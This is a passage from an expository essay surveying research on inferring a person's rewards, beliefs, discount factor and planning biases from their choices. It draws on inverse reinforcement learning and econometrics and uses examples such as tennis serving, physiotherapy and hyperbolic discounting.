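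The win rate implied by a player's inferred beliefs often differed from the player's actual win rate. When Andy Murray served to Novak Djokovic, he won 72% of his service games, but his choices would be optimal for winning the whole game only if his beliefs implied a win rate of 58%. This result depends on how far ahead he plans. Models in which he thinks only about the current point or the current serve fit his choices better, and the beliefs they require imply a win rate of about 72%.

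Anderson and colleagues still conclude that the main problem is mistaken beliefs, not short-sighted planning. Using the probabilities estimated from actual outcomes, they calculated that Murray could win 86.9% of service games with the best strategy and 86.0% by thinking only one point ahead. If his beliefs were accurate, planning further ahead would gain him very little. Across the ten pairs, the best strategy raised the server's chance of winning a game by 6 to 20 percentage points. These figures assume that the receiver does not adapt to the new strategy, which a real opponent eventually would.

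There is also evidence that professionals have little to correct. If a server cannot gain by changing his aim, every direction he uses should win equally often. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, found in nearly half a million serves that men's win rates were very close to this prediction. Anderson and colleagues attribute the disagreement between this result and theirs largely to their model's use of previous serves. When they left previous serves out, they could reject equal chances of winning the point for only two of the ten pairs. Yet in eight of the ten pairs, they found no statistically detectable effect of previous serves on the outcome probabilities.

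They checked whether estimation error could explain the gains by recalculating them under random variations in the probabilities, and the gains held up. This check is weaker than it may seem, because the variations were centred on the same estimates they had used to choose the strategy. The large gains suggest that the best servers in the world misjudge their serves, but I don't consider this settled.

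### When the reward is unknown too

A physiotherapist seldom knows how much a patient values completing a course of treatment. Without knowing this, the physiotherapist can infer from the patient's choices only the product of that value and the patient's believed chance of obtaining it. A value of 2.2 with accurate beliefs therefore fits the choices as well as a value of 4.4 with a believed chance of one half. To choose between these explanations, the physiotherapist needs an assumption about the patient's beliefs.

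One option is to assume what economists call rational expectations, which means that T̂ equals T. Rawat and Rust call this a strong identifying assumption. It is most plausible for someone with long experience and quick feedback, such as a maintenance manager who has replaced engines for years. It is less plausible for a patient recovering from a first injury, who hasn't had the same chance to learn how well the exercises work.

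Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set out the more general problem, with the reward, the believed transitions and the true transitions all unknown. The probability of a record is then a product of two kinds of term:

$$P(\text{record}) \propto \prod_t \pi_{R,\hat T}(a_t \mid s_t)\; T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

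The person's choices depend on R and T̂, while the outcomes depend on T. Nothing in this formula connects T̂ to T, so in their experiments Herman and colleagues assumed the two were equal. This assumption lets the observer use a person's choices as evidence about the world. If a traveller keeps taking the long way round a forest, the observer has some reason to think the forest is hard to cross, even if the record contains no attempt to cross it.

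They tested this with a simulated traveller on a map made from a satellite image. Moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest. Estimating rewards and transitions together gave more accurate estimates of the transitions and better predictions of the traveller's behaviour than estimating the transitions first and then the reward. The advantage was greatest when data were scarce, and the results carried over better to a second map. But the traveller knew the true transitions, so the experiment could not test whether the method would detect a false belief.

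Reddy and colleagues tested a variant that did not assume accurate beliefs and inferred the reward and beliefs together. It recovered the reward better than chance, but much worse than their own method, which first learns the beliefs from tasks with known rewards. Their method can in principle work without known rewards too, but they found that the correct beliefs were then usually too hard to learn.

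### Assuming that beliefs are roughly right

Between exact rational expectations and no restriction at all, an observer can assume that a person's beliefs are probably close to the truth. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, express this with a number λ, which sets how accurate the observer expects the beliefs to be. Their method looks for the reward and beliefs that maximise

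$$\sum_t \Big[\log \pi_{R,\hat T}(a_t \mid s_t) + \lambda \log \hat T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The first part rewards explanations that predict the person's actions. The second part comes from the prior and rewards beliefs that would have predicted the recorded outcomes. With λ at zero, the beliefs only have to explain the actions. As λ grows, they have to agree with what happened wherever there are data. (Setting λ to 1 gives the same objective as Herman and colleagues' experiments, apart from terms that do not depend on the unknowns.)

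The patient's actions favour neither explanation, so the choice between them depends on the value of λ that the observer assumes. In seven of the twenty recorded courses, the patient did both sessions, and each time the second session completed the course. Someone who gave each completion a chance of one half would have assigned those seven outcomes a probability of 1 in 128. With λ at 1, the method therefore favours accurate beliefs over the half-chance belief by 128 to 1. With λ at 0.1, the ratio is only 1.6 to 1.

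Wei and colleagues illustrated this on a 5-by-5 grid, where a simulated expert moved from one corner to a goal in the opposite corner. Their method divided the reward among the squares, and ideally the goal would receive all of it. With λ at 0.001, the goal and the three squares touching it received 51% of the reward, and the method inferred that the expert believed in impossible diagonal moves towards the goal. The same four squares received 95% with λ at 0.5 and 93% with λ at 10. Without a strong enough prior, the method could not properly distinguish a high reward from overoptimistic beliefs about what the actions would do.

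This expert also had accurate beliefs, so a prior in favour of accuracy was bound to help. For a person who is badly mistaken, a high λ could cause the effects of their false beliefs to be wrongly attributed to their reward. Wei and colleagues mainly wanted to learn policies that work reliably from limited data, and they leave the choice of suitable priors for biased people to future work. Their estimates are also hard to interpret as a person's beliefs because, with a high λ, the method fits the recorded transitions closely but its estimates are pessimistic about places that the data do not cover. This pessimism can help a robot avoid risky actions, but it doesn't show that the person was equally pessimistic about those places.

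### Asking instead of guessing

More recent work uses questions to handle differences in what a person and a machine expect. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist also wants to cross the river and see the city centre on the way, but doesn't say so because they don't know the city has a metro and assume every route includes both. A system that knows about the metro could choose a route that reaches the museum but misses what the tourist was looking forward to.

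Tulli and colleagues' method starts with a set of beliefs that the user might hold about the available routes. For each one, it finds the places the user would think unavoidable, because the user might want to visit them without saying so. If the system can visit all of these places on the way to the goal, it doesn't need to ask anything. Otherwise it asks whether particular places matter, choosing questions that minimise the expected cost of asking. The user has to recognise a wanted stop when asked about it, but doesn't have to list every such stop in advance. The researchers evaluated the method in simulated tasks.

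The questions in this method are about what the user wants, but a physiotherapist could directly ask a patient how likely they think the exercises are to work. If the patient says one half, and really acts on that belief, the physiotherapist can distinguish between two explanations that they couldn't tell apart from the record of sessions alone.

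## How can we infer how heavily a person discounts the future?

A patient who skips physiotherapy exercises may be impatient, or may not want recovery very much. The physiotherapist needs to know which, because only an impatient patient could benefit from exercises meant to raise γ. The methods described so far do not help distinguish the two, because they assume γ is known.

An observer who assumes the wrong γ can explain a person's past choices and still mispredict new ones. The earlier patient has a γ of 0.8, values recovery at 20 units, and exercises only when recovery is at most seven sessions away. An observer who assumes a γ of 0.95 can explain this behaviour perfectly, but only by concluding that recovery is worth between 8.6 and 10.1 units. The observer's predictions about the same exercise choices will still be correct. But if a surgeon offered an operation that causes 12 units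 of discomfort and gives the patient a working shoulder the next day, the patient would accept, because recovery tomorrow is worth 0.8 × 20 = 16 units today. The observer would calculate that it is worth at most 9.6 units and predict that the patient will refuse.

Giwa and Lee (2021) give an example with five states in *Estimation of Discount Factor in a Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*. An agent in S1 can go straight to S4 (reward 1) or take a longer route through S2 (reward −8) and S3 (reward 0) to S5 (reward 10). With a discount factor of 0.35, the agent goes to S4. Giwa and Lee gave this behaviour to a maximum-entropy algorithm that assumed a discount factor of 0.9. It inferred rewards of 0.5 for S2, 5.0 for S3, −0.1 for S4 and 9.9 for S5, and the best policy for these rewards sends the agent to S5 rather than S4.

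The example shows how badly an inferred reward can fail, but I doubt that the wrong γ fully explains the failure. With the true rewards, an agent with a γ of 0.9 would also go to S4, because the long route is worth −8 + 0.9² × 10 = 0.1, compared with 1 for S4 on the same scale. The long route is better only if γ is above about 0.95. A reward function that fitted the behaviour therefore existed at the assumed γ, but the algorithm did not find it.

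### Learning γ together with the reward

Giwa and Lee treat γ as one more unknown. They start from Ziebart's 2008 version of maximum entropy, which gives a probability p(τ) to each whole path τ. They choose the probabilities with the greatest entropy, subject to the constraint that the discounted feature counts match those in a record D of N paths:

$$\max_p \; -\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log p(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\tau p(\tau)\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\tau \in D}\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)$$

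With θ as the Lagrange multipliers on the feature counts, setting the derivative to zero makes the probability of a path proportional to the exponential of its discounted reward:

$$p(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta,\gamma)} \exp\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t\, \theta\cdot\phi(s_t)\Big)$$

Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Since γ appears in this formula, we can ask which θ and γ together make the record most probable. If L is the average log-probability of the recorded paths, its gradient for θ is again the observed feature counts minus the predicted ones. Its gradient for γ is

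$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \gamma} = \mathbb{E}_D\Big[\sum_t t\gamma^{t-1}\, \theta\cdot\phi(s_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_p\Big[\sum_t t\gamma^{t-1}\, \theta\cdot\phi(s_t)\Big]$$

The factor tγ^(t−1) is how fast the weight on a reward t steps away grows as γ rises. It is zero for an immediate reward, so the algorithm raises γ when the person collects more delayed reward than the model predicts and lowers γ when they collect less. A penalty keeps γ between 0 and 1.

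Giwa and Lee tested the method only on simulated agents. On a 5-by-5 grid, where each move succeeded 70% of the time, the estimates of γ were within about 0.02 of the true value when few squares had a reward and within about 0.03 when many did. In one test with many rewarded squares and a true γ of 0.8, the estimate improved from 0.79 with 150 recorded paths to 0.80 with 240. On a larger grid with 121 states, the errors were again about 0.02.

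These errors are small, but the agents met the method's assumptions by discounting at a constant rate and knowing the true transitions. Giwa and Lee also acknowledge that different combinations of reward and γ can make the same record equally probable. They expect sparse rewards to reduce this problem, but that helps only if the person's rewards are sparse.

The derivation also has a gap, because it holds γ fixed while matching the feature counts and only afterwards lets γ vary. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) examined the corresponding step for maximum causal entropy in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, and showed that when γ is unknown, the most probable parameters need not reproduce the person's policy. This could happen because the likelihood in that method gives later actions less weight when γ is low, so lowering γ can improve the likelihood simply by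 making more of the recorded actions count for little.

Yao and colleagues' method uses observations of several people who share a reward function but differ in γ, such as intensive-care staff who differ in how quickly they take patients off ventilators. It looks for states where the people's policies can be told apart, and maximises the smallest margin there. Adding up Ng and Russell's margins across people would not work, because it may assign the same γ to people who behave differently. One part of the program searches over sets of discount factors, and another finds the best reward for each set.

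They also prove that when an observer guesses the discount factors wrongly under maximum causal entropy, either no reward function explains everyone's behaviour or exactly one does (up to a constant), and it may be the wrong one. In their experiments with more than two people, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward function to fit, so failing to find one is useful evidence against a guess about γ. But this depends on the people wanting the same thing to the same degree. Two physiotherapy patients who exercise at different rates may differ in how much they want to recover.

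### Why choices alone cannot settle γ

Economists have known since the 1990s that a record of one person's choices is not enough. The reason takes only a few lines of algebra. Suppose σ is 1 and there are two actions: exercising, written 1, and skipping, written 0. Suppose also that skipping has a reward of zero in every state. Under the softmax rule, log π(0 | s) equals Q(s, 0) − V(s). If we write m(s) for −log π(0 | s), which we can calculate from the record, then V(s) = m(s) + Q(s, 0). Because skipping brings no immediate reward, Q(s, 0) is just γ times the expected value of the next state. In matrix form:

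$$V = m + \gamma T_0 V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = (I - \gamma T_0)^{-1} m$$

For any γ we care to try, this gives the value of every state. The log-odds of exercising in state s, written ℓ(s), are the difference between Q(s, 1) and Q(s, 0):

$$\ell(s) = R(s,1) + \gamma\,\big[T_1(s) - T_0(s)\big]\,V$$

T₁(s) and T₀(s) are the rows of transition probabilities for the two actions. R(s, 1) is now the only unknown, so we can solve for it. So for every γ from 0 up to (but not including) 1, exactly one reward function reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and more data of the same kind would not narrow the choice.

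Most economists have responded by picking a value. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, note that most studies fix γ between 0.9 and 0.99, although studies that estimate it often find lower values. The choice matters because economists use these models to predict responses to policies that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have been high for so long that past data give little direct evidence of what a tax cut would do.

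### Changing the future but not the present

Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, narrow down γ using the outside knowledge that two situations give the same immediate reward but differ in their consequences for the future. Economists call this an exclusion restriction.

One example comes from research on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. In the data, patients whose drug spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510 paid 25% of the cost of further prescriptions. Above $2,510 they paid the full cost, until their spending reached $5,726. A prescription costs a patient the same today whether they have already spent $1,000 or $2,400, but at $2,400 they are much closer to paying full price. A patient who ignores the future will not cut back until they cross the threshold, while one who looks ahead will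 start earlier. How much earlier they start is evidence about the discount factor γ.

If the immediate rewards in states s₁ and s₂ are equal, subtracting one log-odds equation from the other removes the reward altogether:

$$\ell(s_1) - \ell(s_2) = \gamma\,\big[T_1(s_1) - T_0(s_1) - T_1(s_2) + T_0(s_2)\big]\,(I - \gamma T_0)^{-1} m$$

The left-hand side is the observed difference in behaviour, and γ is the only unknown on the right.

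Abbring and Daljord illustrate this with a simplified model of women deciding in each period whether to work. A woman's experience tends to rise when she works and fall when she doesn't. The job is equally unrewarding for novices and learners, but seasoned workers get much more from it. Novices work 44% of the time and learners 56%. Because the job's immediate reward is the same for both, the difference must come from future rewards. A learner is one step from the better rewards and, unlike a novice, has experience to lose. The equation has a single solution, γ = 0.80, which is the value Abbring and Daljord used to generate the behaviour.

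The equation can also have more than one solution. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 explain the same choices equally well. A person may respond weakly because they care little about a large difference in the future, or because they care a lot about a small one. They prove that the number of solutions is finite once we exclude values very close to 1. The later paper *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) shows that there can be no more solutions than there are states. A second exclusion restriction may help to choose among them, since the true γ has to solve both equations. If no γ solves both, the model or one of the restrictions is wrong.

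In some problems, the equation always has a single solution for γ. For example, when Harold Zurcher replaced a bus engine, the mileage went back to zero whatever it had been before, which makes the right-hand side a simple multiple of γ. But in this case the restriction would require a bus to cost the same to run at two different mileages, which Abbring and Daljord consider questionable.

A physiotherapist would run into the same difficulty. The obvious restriction is to assume that a session is equally unpleasant at the beginning and near the end of the treatment, so that any change in how often the patient exercises reflects the approach of recovery. But a shoulder probably hurts less as it heals, so the physiotherapist would attribute to discounting a change that was partly due to reduced pain.

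Even with a good restriction, the estimated γ may not reflect a person's patience in general. Abbring and colleagues describe an earlier study of households buying margarine. It assumed that the price of a rival brand affects the future, because people tend to stick with a brand, but not how much they enjoy the brand they buy today. The estimated γ was 0.41 a week, so a reward four weeks away would count for less than 3% as much as the same reward today. It is hard to believe these households were so impatient about everything. The estimate may mostly reflect how little thought people give to future margarine prices.

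### Using less knowledge, or a deadline

Hao and colleagues use weaker assumptions about the reward. An economist may be unwilling to assume that two rewards are equal, but confident that rewards rise with profits, or that each additional unit of a good adds less reward than the one before. These assumptions give inequalities that γ must satisfy, so the result is often a range of possible values.

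They applied this to farmers' crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. In one group of fields, farmers planted corn after corn about 40% of the time. For these fields, assuming that a crop's payoff rises with its market profitability put γ between 0.681 and 0.848. A dollar next year would then be worth 68 to 85 cents today, which is less than most studies assume. This seems very impatient for a business. It might reflect expensive credit or something about farming that the model leaves out, but either way the result is a good reason to check before setting γ at 0.95.

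*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions* (Liu and Lin, 2026) uses the passage of time instead. In its example, a firm decides at each date whether to repair a machine. The immediate costs and benefits stay the same, but the future value of a repair changes as the firm's contract runs out. Comparing the same machine condition at two dates removes the immediate reward and leaves γ multiplied by an unknown change in future values, so any γ fits. A third date allows a second comparison, which eliminates the unknown change.

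Suppose the machine is either in good condition or worn. Let ℓ_t be the log-odds of repairing a machine in good condition at date t, and let h_t be the difference between the two conditions in −log π(no repair). Let d be the effect of a repair on the chance that the machine is worn at the next date. Finally, let ρ be how much more likely an unrepaired machine is to be worn next time if it is worn now. Then

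$$\ell_1 - \ell_2 = \gamma\,\big[\,d\,(h_2 - h_3) + \rho\,(\ell_2 - \ell_3)\,\big]$$

In Liu and Lin's example, d is −0.20, ρ is 0.50, and firms repair machines in good condition 25.2%, 27.2% and 33.6% of the time at the three dates. The left-hand side is −0.1057 and the bracket is −0.1321, so γ is 0.80. The observer does not need to know what happens after the third date.

With more than two conditions, the method may need additional dates. It also needs a lot of data, because it depends on small changes in probabilities. In a simulation with four conditions and a true γ of 0.8, the typical error was still about 0.055 with a million recorded histories, even in the version designed to be more informative about γ. Nobody will have a million histories of one patient. A clinic could pool its patients' histories, but only by assuming that all the patients have the same γ and rewards.

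### People whose preferences reverse

All the methods so far assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward by the same γ. A well-known example from the economist Richard Thaler suggests that people do not always discount this way. Some people prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. With exponential discounting, the first choice requires a daily γ below 0.5 and the second requires one above 0.5. As the year passes, the distant choice becomes the immediate one and the person changes their mind, which is called a preference reversal.

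Hyperbolic discounting allows such reversals. It gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience. The weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly. If k is 2 and each step is a day, two apples tomorrow are worth only two thirds of an apple today, but a year from now one extra day makes almost no difference.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is a simpler approximation. It gives rewards at successive steps the weights

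$$1,\; \beta\gamma,\; \beta\gamma^2,\; \beta\gamma^3,\; \dots$$

Here β, between 0 and 1, is a present-bias factor that reduces the weight on everything after the present moment, and γ is the usual discount factor, which economists who use this model write as δ. When β is 1, the model is the same as exponential discounting.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show the consequences with a gym example. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. Going home at any point has a reward of zero. With k at 1, the successive weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home looks better.

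What this person does depends on how they deal with their own inconsistency. Skalse and Abate distinguish three kinds of policy:

- A resolute person sticks to the original plan, so they buy the membership and exercise.
- A naive person expects to follow the plan but reconsiders at every step, so they buy the membership and then go home.
- A sophisticated person foresees the change of mind and never buys the membership.

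Evans and colleagues had earlier built naive and sophisticated planners into an inference method. Under exponential discounting, the three policies are the same.

### Separating present bias from ordinary impatience

Abbring and colleagues ask whether an observer can recover both β and γ for a sophisticated person. Data from two periods are not enough, because the only future reward is weighted by βγ, so any pair with the same product fits. With three or more periods and two exclusion restrictions, usually only a finite number of pairs fit, and there may be only one.

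Estimating β and γ separately is much harder. Abbring and colleagues simulated a million people choosing over three periods, with β at 0.8 and γ at 0.5, and repeated this 100 times. The estimates of the product were close to the true 0.4, but the separate estimates of β and γ were spread along the curve of pairs whose product is about 0.4. This is because β and γ enter the equations almost interchangeably, and only a small part of the behaviour depends on which is which. When the researchers fitted an ordinary exponential model to the same kind of data, they got a γ of 0.40, and one could not tell from that number alone that present bias was involved.

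*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2022) proves that changes in behaviour over time can identify a unique β and γ. The proof requires a known end date, rewards that stay constant over time, and pairs of actions with equal immediate rewards. It also assumes that the person is sophisticated. Tsubota explains that the degree of naivety depends on what people expect themselves to do later, which the record of choices does not show. Naivety is a false belief about one's own future behaviour, so it is as hard to infer from choices as the false beliefs discussed earlier.

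Abbring and colleagues suggest looking more directly for preference reversals. Someone who pays to limit their future options, for example by locking away savings, shows that they expect to be tempted. For a physiotherapist, a patient's request for a booked session with a cancellation fee might be more informative than months of exercise records. But this would only identify people who know about their bias, since a naive patient would see no reason to pay.

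### When even the discount function is known

One way to define what would be best for a person is what they would do if they discounted the future consistently, that is, exponentially. Skalse and Abate prove that we generally cannot infer this from the person's behaviour, even with unlimited data and exact knowledge of how they discount. For almost any decision problem that is certain to end, and for any reward function, another reward function produces exactly the same behaviour but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting. The main exception is when the chosen exponential discount factor γ equals the person's own weight on a reward one step away.

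A second naive person in the gym example might also have a k of 1, but get a reward of 1 from buying the membership, −2 from exercising and 2 from the benefits. Before buying, this person sees no point in exercising but likes the membership itself, so buying is worth 1. After buying, exercising is worth −2 + 1 = −1. These values are the same as the first person's, so under softmax choice the two people behave identically at every step. Yet with an exponential γ of 0.9, the first person should exercise after buying, because −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11, while the second should go home, because −2 + 0.9 × 2 = −0.2.

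The result holds for exponential as well as hyperbolic discounting. For example, it applies if a person has a γ of 0.8 and we want to know what they should do with a γ of 0.95. A physiotherapist therefore cannot work out from skipped sessions alone whether a patient would exercise if they discounted the future less. The theorem allows every possible reward function, including strange ones, so outside knowledge can still help. If we know that nobody enjoys paying for a gym membership, we can reject the second explanation.

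## Can the whole decision process be inferred at once?

The methods described so far mostly infer one or two parts of a person's decision problem and take the others as known. But a physiotherapist may not know the patient's rewards, beliefs, discount factor or planner. The planner is the process that turns rewards and beliefs into a policy, such as softmax choice or looking only three steps ahead.

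Nobody can infer all of this from behaviour alone, because any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner can be anything at all. Researchers who want to infer several parts together therefore have to fix something in advance. They have tried four main strategies:

| Strategy | Fixed in advance | Left to infer |
|---|---|---|
| List the possible biases | The forms that mistakes can take; how actions work | Rewards, beliefs about the situation, discount rate, type of planner, noise |
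| Learn the planner from examples | How actions work; either some of the rewards or a near-optimal starting point | The planner and the unknown rewards |
| Fix the reward | What the person should want; γ; what an unbiased person would believe | Noise, optimism, readiness to change beliefs |
| Fix the planner | Near-optimal planning; γ; the structure of the task | Rewards, believed transitions, beliefs at each moment |

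### Listing the possible biases

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) infers a person's preferences together with their false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. The paper mentions someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

In their main example, two people are looking for lunch. A doughnut shop has two identical branches, one near the starting point and one on the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe. Alice sets off on the shortest route to the cafe, but stops at the second branch and eats doughnuts. This is a poor choice even if she prefers doughnuts, because the first branch was closer. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the second branch, and reaches the cafe.

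Hyperbolic discounting can explain both walks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that doughnuts are worth 10 and the cafe 19, and that a reward n steps away has weight 1/(1 + n). The near branch is four steps away, the second branch five, and the cafe seven by the short route or eight by the long one. At the start, the cafe is worth 19/8 ≈ 2.4 to Alice and the near branch 10/5 = 2.0, so she heads for the cafe. One step from the second branch, doughnuts are worth 10/2 = 5 and the cafe 19/4 = 4.75, so she goes in for doughnuts. Beth has the same preferences but foresees this, so she takes the long route. At the start, the cafe by that route is worth 19/9 ≈ 2.1 to her, which is still more than the near branch.

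In the terms of the gym example, Alice is naive and Beth sophisticated. Let Q_d(s, a) be the value, judged from now, of taking action a in state s after a delay of d steps. Then

$$Q_d(s,a) = \frac{R(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[Q_{d+1}(s',a')\big]$$

The next state s′ comes from the transition model, and the next action a′ comes from the person's prediction of what they will do. A naive person predicts a′ with a softmax over Q_{d+1}, as though they will still measure delays from today. A sophisticated person predicts it with a softmax over Q₀, which is how they will actually choose.

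Evans and colleagues treat the rewards, the beliefs about which restaurants are open, k, the noise and the type of planner as unknown. They give every combination a prior probability and update it with Bayes' rule. From Alice's walk, they infer that she is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the cafe, but only slightly. With the numbers above, the cafe would have to be worth between 16 and 20. If it were worth less, she would have gone to the near branch, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past the second one.

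False beliefs add more possible explanations. Alice may not have known the near branch was open. Beth may have been heading for a noodle shop on the longer route, without knowing it was closed.

Evans and colleagues then compared the model with human judgements. In one experiment, 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had already seen the walker go to the cafe twice. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. In another, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations. Like the model, they favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over time inconsistency. The model did so because temptation explains these walks only if the rewards fall in a narrow range.

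In a third experiment, the same walker ate doughnuts twice and reached the cafe once, by Beth's longer route. The model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the cafe, and 54% of the 50 participants agreed. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and has to treat the detour as noise.

This is limited support for the model. The 95% interval around the 54% is plus or minus 7 points, so it includes an even split. The walker is also imaginary, so nobody can check what the walker wanted. The experiments test whether the model's inferences about other people match the ones humans make, which may themselves be wrong.

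*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) reports much closer agreement in a simpler setting, where 100 people watched a player collect keys from boxes to reach one of four gems. A player who needs a blue key but walks past a box presumably doesn't believe the box contains one. The model's estimates correlated with people's judgements at 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for statements about beliefs. But the model assumes that the player knows what is in every box and plans almost rationally, so it never has to distinguish between a preference, a false belief and a bias.

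### Learning the planner from examples

A list of biases may leave out the one that matters. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a neural network can learn a person's planner from data instead. The network takes a map and a reward function as input and produces a policy. Its layers approximate repeated rounds of the Bellman equation, but training can change the calculation to fit the person's mistakes.

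If the rewards are known, a computer can adjust the network until its output matches the person's policy. Once the network has learned the planner, the computer can hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards instead. Both steps assume that the person plans the same way in similar tasks.

Shah and colleagues tried two versions:

- With some known rewards, they trained the planner on 7,000 policies whose rewards they knew, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000 policies.
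- With no known rewards, they first trained the network to copy an optimal planner on 7,000 simulated tasks. They used it to make a first guess at the rewards behind 8,000 observed policies, then adjusted the planner and rewards together.

The second version uses a near-optimal starting point to rule out absurd explanations. Someone who maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who minimises its negative, so a network without this starting point could infer the opposite of what a person wants.

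The tests used simulated people on 14-by-14 grids where seven squares had rewards and moves sometimes went sideways. One simulated person was optimal. The others were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted planner who noticed only nearby rewards, and two who were over- or underconfident that their moves would succeed. Each also had a version with softmax noise, which made twelve in total. Shah and colleagues planned optimally with each inferred reward, then measured how much of the best possible true reward this earned:

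| Planner used for inference | Average of all twelve | Optimal person | Optimal except for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network, assumes softmax choice | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Network, learned with some known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Exact calculation, assumes optimality | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

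On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. But even when the person was optimal, the network that assumed optimality scored 87.3%, against 98.1% for the exact calculation, because the network only approximates planning. The exact calculation also beat both learned planners on all five biased people without noise, even though it wrongly assumed they were optimal. It scored 96.1% for the naive discounter, for example, while the better learned planner scored 91.1%.

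Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their results support this for people who make no random slips. When there was such noise, the exact planner often failed, and its average over all twelve was well below that of either learned planner. An exact planner that allowed for the right amount of noise might have done well throughout, but the study did not include one.

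The study also found that a method can predict actions well and still infer the wrong rewards. Without the near-optimal start, joint training of the planner and rewards predicted the optimal person's actions in new mazes better than any other method, at 72%, but the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the best possible score. The exact calculation made the worst predictions, at 26%, partly because several actions are often equally good, but its inferred rewards were nearly perfect. Joint training scored the same 2.6% for all twelve simulated people, so it probably fit their behaviour by changing the planner and learned almost nothing about the rewards.

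### Going straight from behaviour to rewards

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, avoid learning a planner at all. They also start with examples of behaviour whose rewards are known, but train a network to predict the rewards directly. One part of the network, f, condenses the recorded behaviour into a short numerical summary. Another part, g, uses the summary to predict the reward of any state s. Training minimises the average squared error:

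$$\min_{f,\,g}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(g(s,\, f(\text{behaviour})) - R(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

On Shah and colleagues' benchmark, this method scored close to the maximum for all twelve simulated people and matched or beat the planner learned from known rewards for each of them. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that it did better because it never has to approximate the person's planning and then work backwards through the approximation.

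The behaviour doesn't have to be an attempt to reach the goal. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a target, but the demonstrations showed the arm only reaching towards the target. A robot trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Standard imitation methods made no progress. Even behaviour that is always wrong can be informative. If an arm always reaches for the mirror image of its goal, a network can learn from enough examples to reverse the error.

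This works only if the class of behaviour stays the same between training and use. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, as the number of examples grows, the predicted reward approaches the expected reward given the behaviour, assuming that the network is flexible enough and that training finds the best fit. The people's biases don't have to be known, but new people must have the same mixture of biases as those in the examples. A network trained on patients who skip sessions because of pain would give wrong predictions for a patient who skips them because they seem useless. A treatment that made patients less impatient would also break this condition, because they would no longer behave like the patients in the training data.

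The method also needs many known rewards. In a harder version of the pick-and-place task, where the arm circled around the wrong place, the robot closed 78% of the distance after training on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states each, it closed only 2%. The simulator supplied these labels. A clinic has no such source of true rewards for its patients, although Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that future work could estimate them from stated preferences or other signals.

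This method estimates the person's reward but not their beliefs or discount factor, so it does not infer the whole decision process. The reward may be enough for a robot that will do the task itself, but a physiotherapist would learn what the patient wants without learning why the patient isn't achieving it.

### Fixing the reward and inferring the bias

Sometimes an investigator is willing to say what a person should aim for and wants to know how the person falls short. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) provides a general framework for such questions. It divides a decision model into normative parts, which the investigator fixes, and descriptive parts, which a computer infers from behaviour. Ordinary IRL is the special case in which the reward is the only descriptive part.

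Their main example, inverse bounded rational control, fixes the reward and infers three features of how a person thinks. It applies to people who cannot see the true state, such as a doctor who does not know whether a patient is ill. The doctor has a belief b, which gives a probability to each possible state, and acts on that belief. Two of the features appear in these formulas:

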